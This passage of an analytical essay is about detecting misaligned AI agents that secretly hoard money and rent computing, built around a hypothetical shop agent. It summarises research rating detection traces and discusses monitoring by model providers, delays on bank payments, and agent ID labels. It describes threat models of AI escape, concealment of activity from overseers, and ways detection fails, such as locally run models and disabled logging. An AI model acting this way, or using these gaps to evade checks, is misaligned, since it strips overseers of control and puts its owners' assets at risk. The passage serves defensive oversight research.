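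The proposal also relies on AIs' need for resources. An AI manager that delegated carelessly might lose the company's assets to an AI with other goals, so it would delegate only to AIs whose goals matched its own. Companies that delegated carelessly would tend to run out of money. In the long run, each surviving company would act like one agent with one set of goals, and courts could deter it with fines.

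This would make it clearer whom to punish, but fines deter an AI only while it expects that the courts can collect them. An AI planning to put itself beyond its owner's reach has less reason to fear fines. The same selection would also favour companies whose AIs were united behind a misaligned goal, as long as they managed their money well.

### Computing power and model providers

Birch's agent is saving to rent computers, and the rental will leave records. Cloud companies know who rents their machines. Model providers, which run AI models for customers over the internet, know how many requests each account sends.

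*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether investigators could use such traces to find AI systems operating outside human control. It reviews methods for tracking hackers and for investigating with public information, and draws on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations. The project took twelve weeks, and the paper calls its assessment preliminary.

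Bollinger and colleagues use two threat models. In the first, a power-seeking agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money. In the second, institutional compromise, an agent with legitimate access goes beyond what its employer intended. Their example is a defence ministry's supply system that makes more and more decisions by itself while giving its overseers satisfactory explanations. They think AI already has the abilities that institutional compromise requires. Birch's agent fits the second model while it saves and the first once it rents computers for itself. Bollinger and colleagues expect outside traces to become easier to find at that transition.

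They rated twelve traces by how feasible it is to detect them and how much they would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Published conversations in which an AI manipulates users or defies instructions | High | High |
| Far more work, or far more skill, than a task needs | High | High |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
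| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with regulators' access | High |
| Purchasing records, budgets and official filings | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked access keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Security of companies that supply AI products | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
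| Strange chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already looked for the first trace. It searched more than 183,000 published conversations and found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, though some of that rise could reflect more people using AI agents and posting what happened. The method relies on users complaining about misbehaviour they see, so it would miss Birch, whose owner has nothing to complain about.

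#### Why model providers have the best view

Bollinger and colleagues consider traffic to model providers the most reliable of the infrastructure traces, and a cybersecurity director they interviewed called monitoring it "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The most capable models need at least 8 to 16 specialised chips, and some designs need 72 or more, so only a few companies run them on a large scale. An agent that depends on such a model must send a request to one of those companies each time it reasons.

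An outsider watching the network would see only that Birch contacts a model provider, as Alder and many other businesses do. The provider can also see how much Birch uses the model and often what Birch asks it. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that a highly active agent could produce 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day, costing about $75. If Birch normally spends $1,000 a month on computing, running one such copy on the same account would more than triple the bill. The $96,000 reserve would pay for the copy for about three and a half years.

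These records could expose diverted computing, which makes it harder for a misaligned agent to hide by resembling lawful ones. Hiding among millions of accounts also becomes harder, because a few large providers could search them with the same software. But until the misaligned agent buys extra computing, its records match those of Alder's agent.

Providers would also have to examine their records and understand what they saw. A month after *Signals in the Noise* appeared, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI took weeks to connect the warning signs, even though it was running the models itself. Some providers also let business customers turn off logging of what they send and receive, which leaves even less to examine.

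Outside investigators would have to get the records from the providers. One interviewee thought companies were "deeply unlikely" to share safety data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic answer. Bollinger and colleagues still recommend trying voluntary sharing, because they doubt that politicians will soon require disclosure. Their model is the groups in which banks exchange warnings about fraud. Banks took years to build those groups, so a slow takeoff would help by giving providers more time to build similar ones.

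#### Models that people run themselves

An agent whose model runs on its owner's machine sends no requests to a provider, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that it leaves almost no traces visible from outside. A software engineer they interviewed said models on hardware costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart". That eases the concern somewhat for cheap machines, but not for companies that can afford a rack of chips, and downloadable models keep improving. One study they cite found 8,608 collections of downloadable models that people had modified to weaken their safeguards, with 43.1 million downloads in total. For locally run agents, the best remaining records may be those of the machine's purchase and complaints from people who deal with the agent.

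#### What financial records add

Bollinger and colleagues treat financial intelligence as supporting evidence. For an escaped agent, unusual bills, purchases of computing and cryptocurrency payments could corroborate evidence from network traffic. For an agent inside an institution, all the payments are authorised, so investigators would have to ask whether its decisions still serve the institution. Bollinger and colleagues found little research on the financial traces agents leave and list it as a priority. Monitoring network traffic may be the best way to find a runaway AI, but it would not reveal an AI that was still gradually accumulating money in a bank account.

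The interviewees also disagreed about how much technical traces could achieve. The same software engineer thought it would be futile to try to tell agents' activity from people's, and recommended investigating agents as if they were human suspects. A security engineer said that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that looking for known patterns worked better. Identifying those patterns requires known cases, but in June 2026 the authors warned that they had not validated their methods on real incidents because nobody had confirmed any. The Hugging Face attack has since provided a case to test the methods on, but no AI built up wealth in it.

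### What the money is finally spent on

Earning and saving look much the same whatever the goal, but spending differs. In a bad season, Alder spends its reserve on rent and suppliers, while Birch spends its reserve on computers that the shop doesn't need. Of the four records, only those of final spending bear directly on camouflage by purpose.

The business, its bank and its suppliers hold these records. Large companies and public bodies also publish some of them as accounts, budgets and contracts. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for contracts going to fewer suppliers, or budgets that drift from the stated strategy. Many of these records go back decades, so analysts can compare an institution before and after it brought in AI. But a poster shop publishes very little, so outsiders would not know what Birch had bought.

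The main weakness is that the evidence appears only when the agent acts. If the agent spent the whole reserve in an afternoon, its owner would learn of the plan from the bank statement too late to stop it. The record becomes useful if payments are delayed. Suppose the bank held any payment of more than $5,000 from the reserve to a new kind of supplier for two days and asked the owner to confirm it. The rule would rarely affect Alder, because its reserve pays familiar bills, but Birch's owner would get a message about a computer rental. The bank could apply the rule without anyone knowing that the agent is misaligned.

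Buying computing becomes a weaker clue as AI spreads through the economy, because lawful AI businesses buy it too. If half of all online shops rented extra computers every December to handle Christmas orders, Birch's owner might well approve the payment without questioning it.

Hadfield and Koh describe an economic model by Ely and Szentes that shows an extreme case of this difficulty. In the model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than the rest. If buyers cannot perfectly distinguish the mutants from sound machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome. All economic activity then consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. Real owners can switch machines off and governments can intervene, so the model is better read as a warning against relying on prices alone than as a forecast.

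Even if nobody could identify a single misaligned firm, statisticians could track what share of the economy's computing ultimately serves people and what share goes into making more AI. A rise in the second share would be a reason to investigate but not proof of misalignment, because a lawful investment boom would raise it too.

### Learning what is normal for an agent

A large population of labelled agents would help investigators learn how ordinary agents behave. Banks learned to spot suspicious accounts by studying people, and an opinion article in American Banker warns that agents' continuous transfers can confuse those checks. An agent that moved Alder's reserve every night to whichever bank paid the most interest might look like a money launderer by itself, but it would look ordinary when compared with a thousand other savings agents.

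Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest giving agents an entrance to online services separate from the one people use, which would produce separate data on agents' transactions. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that governments could use statistics based on identifiers to learn how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

Narrow comparisons are especially useful because they lower the false positive rate, which matters most in a search for rare cases. Suppose shops of all kinds pay between $5 and $8 for a picture frame, so Birch's $6.90 attracts no attention. Now suppose 5,000 labelled agents run poster shops on the same model as Birch's, and 99 percent of them pay between $5.80 and $6.30. Birch is then one of at most 50 shops that need an explanation. This comparison would be impossible without the labels.

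Labels could reveal a pattern that no single account shows. Suppose poster shops' reserves have a standard deviation of two months' spending. The average for 5,000 shops then has a standard error of about 0.03 months (2/√5,000). If 5,000 shops using one model held an average of 0.2 months more in reserves than 5,000 similar shops using another, the difference would be about five times its standard error (0.2/0.04), far too large to be chance. The first model might just be more cautious, but its developer would have reason to investigate.

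This method would fail in two cases. If every widely used model had picked up the same tendency to hoard, no model would stand out. And if misaligned agents saved exactly what lawful agents would save, as Birch's agent does, the averages would be the same.

### Privacy, cost and gaps between countries

Labels that identify AI agents also expose their users. A record of everything a personal assistant bought would reveal its owner's health, politics and habits. *IDs for AI Systems* warns that thieves could steal such records, governments could demand them, and companies could use them to rank customers unfairly. Losing anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers.

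Cryptography offers a partial solution. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes credentials that let a holder prove one fact, such as having passed a bank's identity check, without revealing a name. A shop could then show that a real, verified person was behind its agent. But a credential that conceals more is less useful to investigators trying to connect accounts. If one person owned 100 accounts, and each proved only that its owner was verified, nobody could tell that they all had the same owner. A trusted intermediary that could look up names under a court order would be a reasonable compromise, though it would also attract hackers.

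Labelling costs money, and it would burden small businesses and people who run their own models the most. If banks accepted only agents from large providers, those people would have to switch or stop using agents for payments. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests a free, automatic service to give them IDs. It also recommends starting with limited trials, focusing on uses such as large financial transactions, and letting agents without IDs keep some access. That seems sensible for ordinary purchases, but a misaligned AI that needed only small payments could use any exception made for them.

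Labels can also save businesses money, so lawful agents are more likely to carry them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a system called KYAPay that combines a verified identity with payment details, so an agent can sign up for a new service and pay for it in one step. If unlabelled agents had to wait for a manual check, most shop owners would want the label, which would leave fewer unlabelled agents to search. Suppose that 990,000 of a million agents had labels and that all 100 misaligned ones avoided them. An unlabelled agent would have a 1 percent chance of being misaligned, compared with 0.01 percent for an agent picked from the full million. Birch's agent would not be among the unlabelled ones, because its owner would have registered it on the first day.

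Gaps in coverage between countries are harder to fix. A register in one country doesn't cover companies in another, and a foreign investigator may be unable to get a model provider's records. But countries don't all have to adopt the same law. Secure web connections became standard without central enforcement, largely because browsers began to warn people about sites that lacked them. If the largest banks and payment companies were similarly suspicious of unlabelled agents, businesses elsewhere would have a strong reason to label theirs.

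Such pressure works best early. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that agents had trouble with websites designed for people, so a simpler entrance made for agents could attract them, though this advantage may not last. The American banks that blocked outside agents in October 2026 offered them no such entrance for payments, and an agent that gets through with its owner's password doesn't help anyone learn how normal agents behave. If labelling begins when 10,000 agents are trading, officials can check 10,000 owners and add newcomers as they arrive, but if it begins after there are a million, they will have to check a million owners while the businesses that depend on those agents lobby for exemptions.
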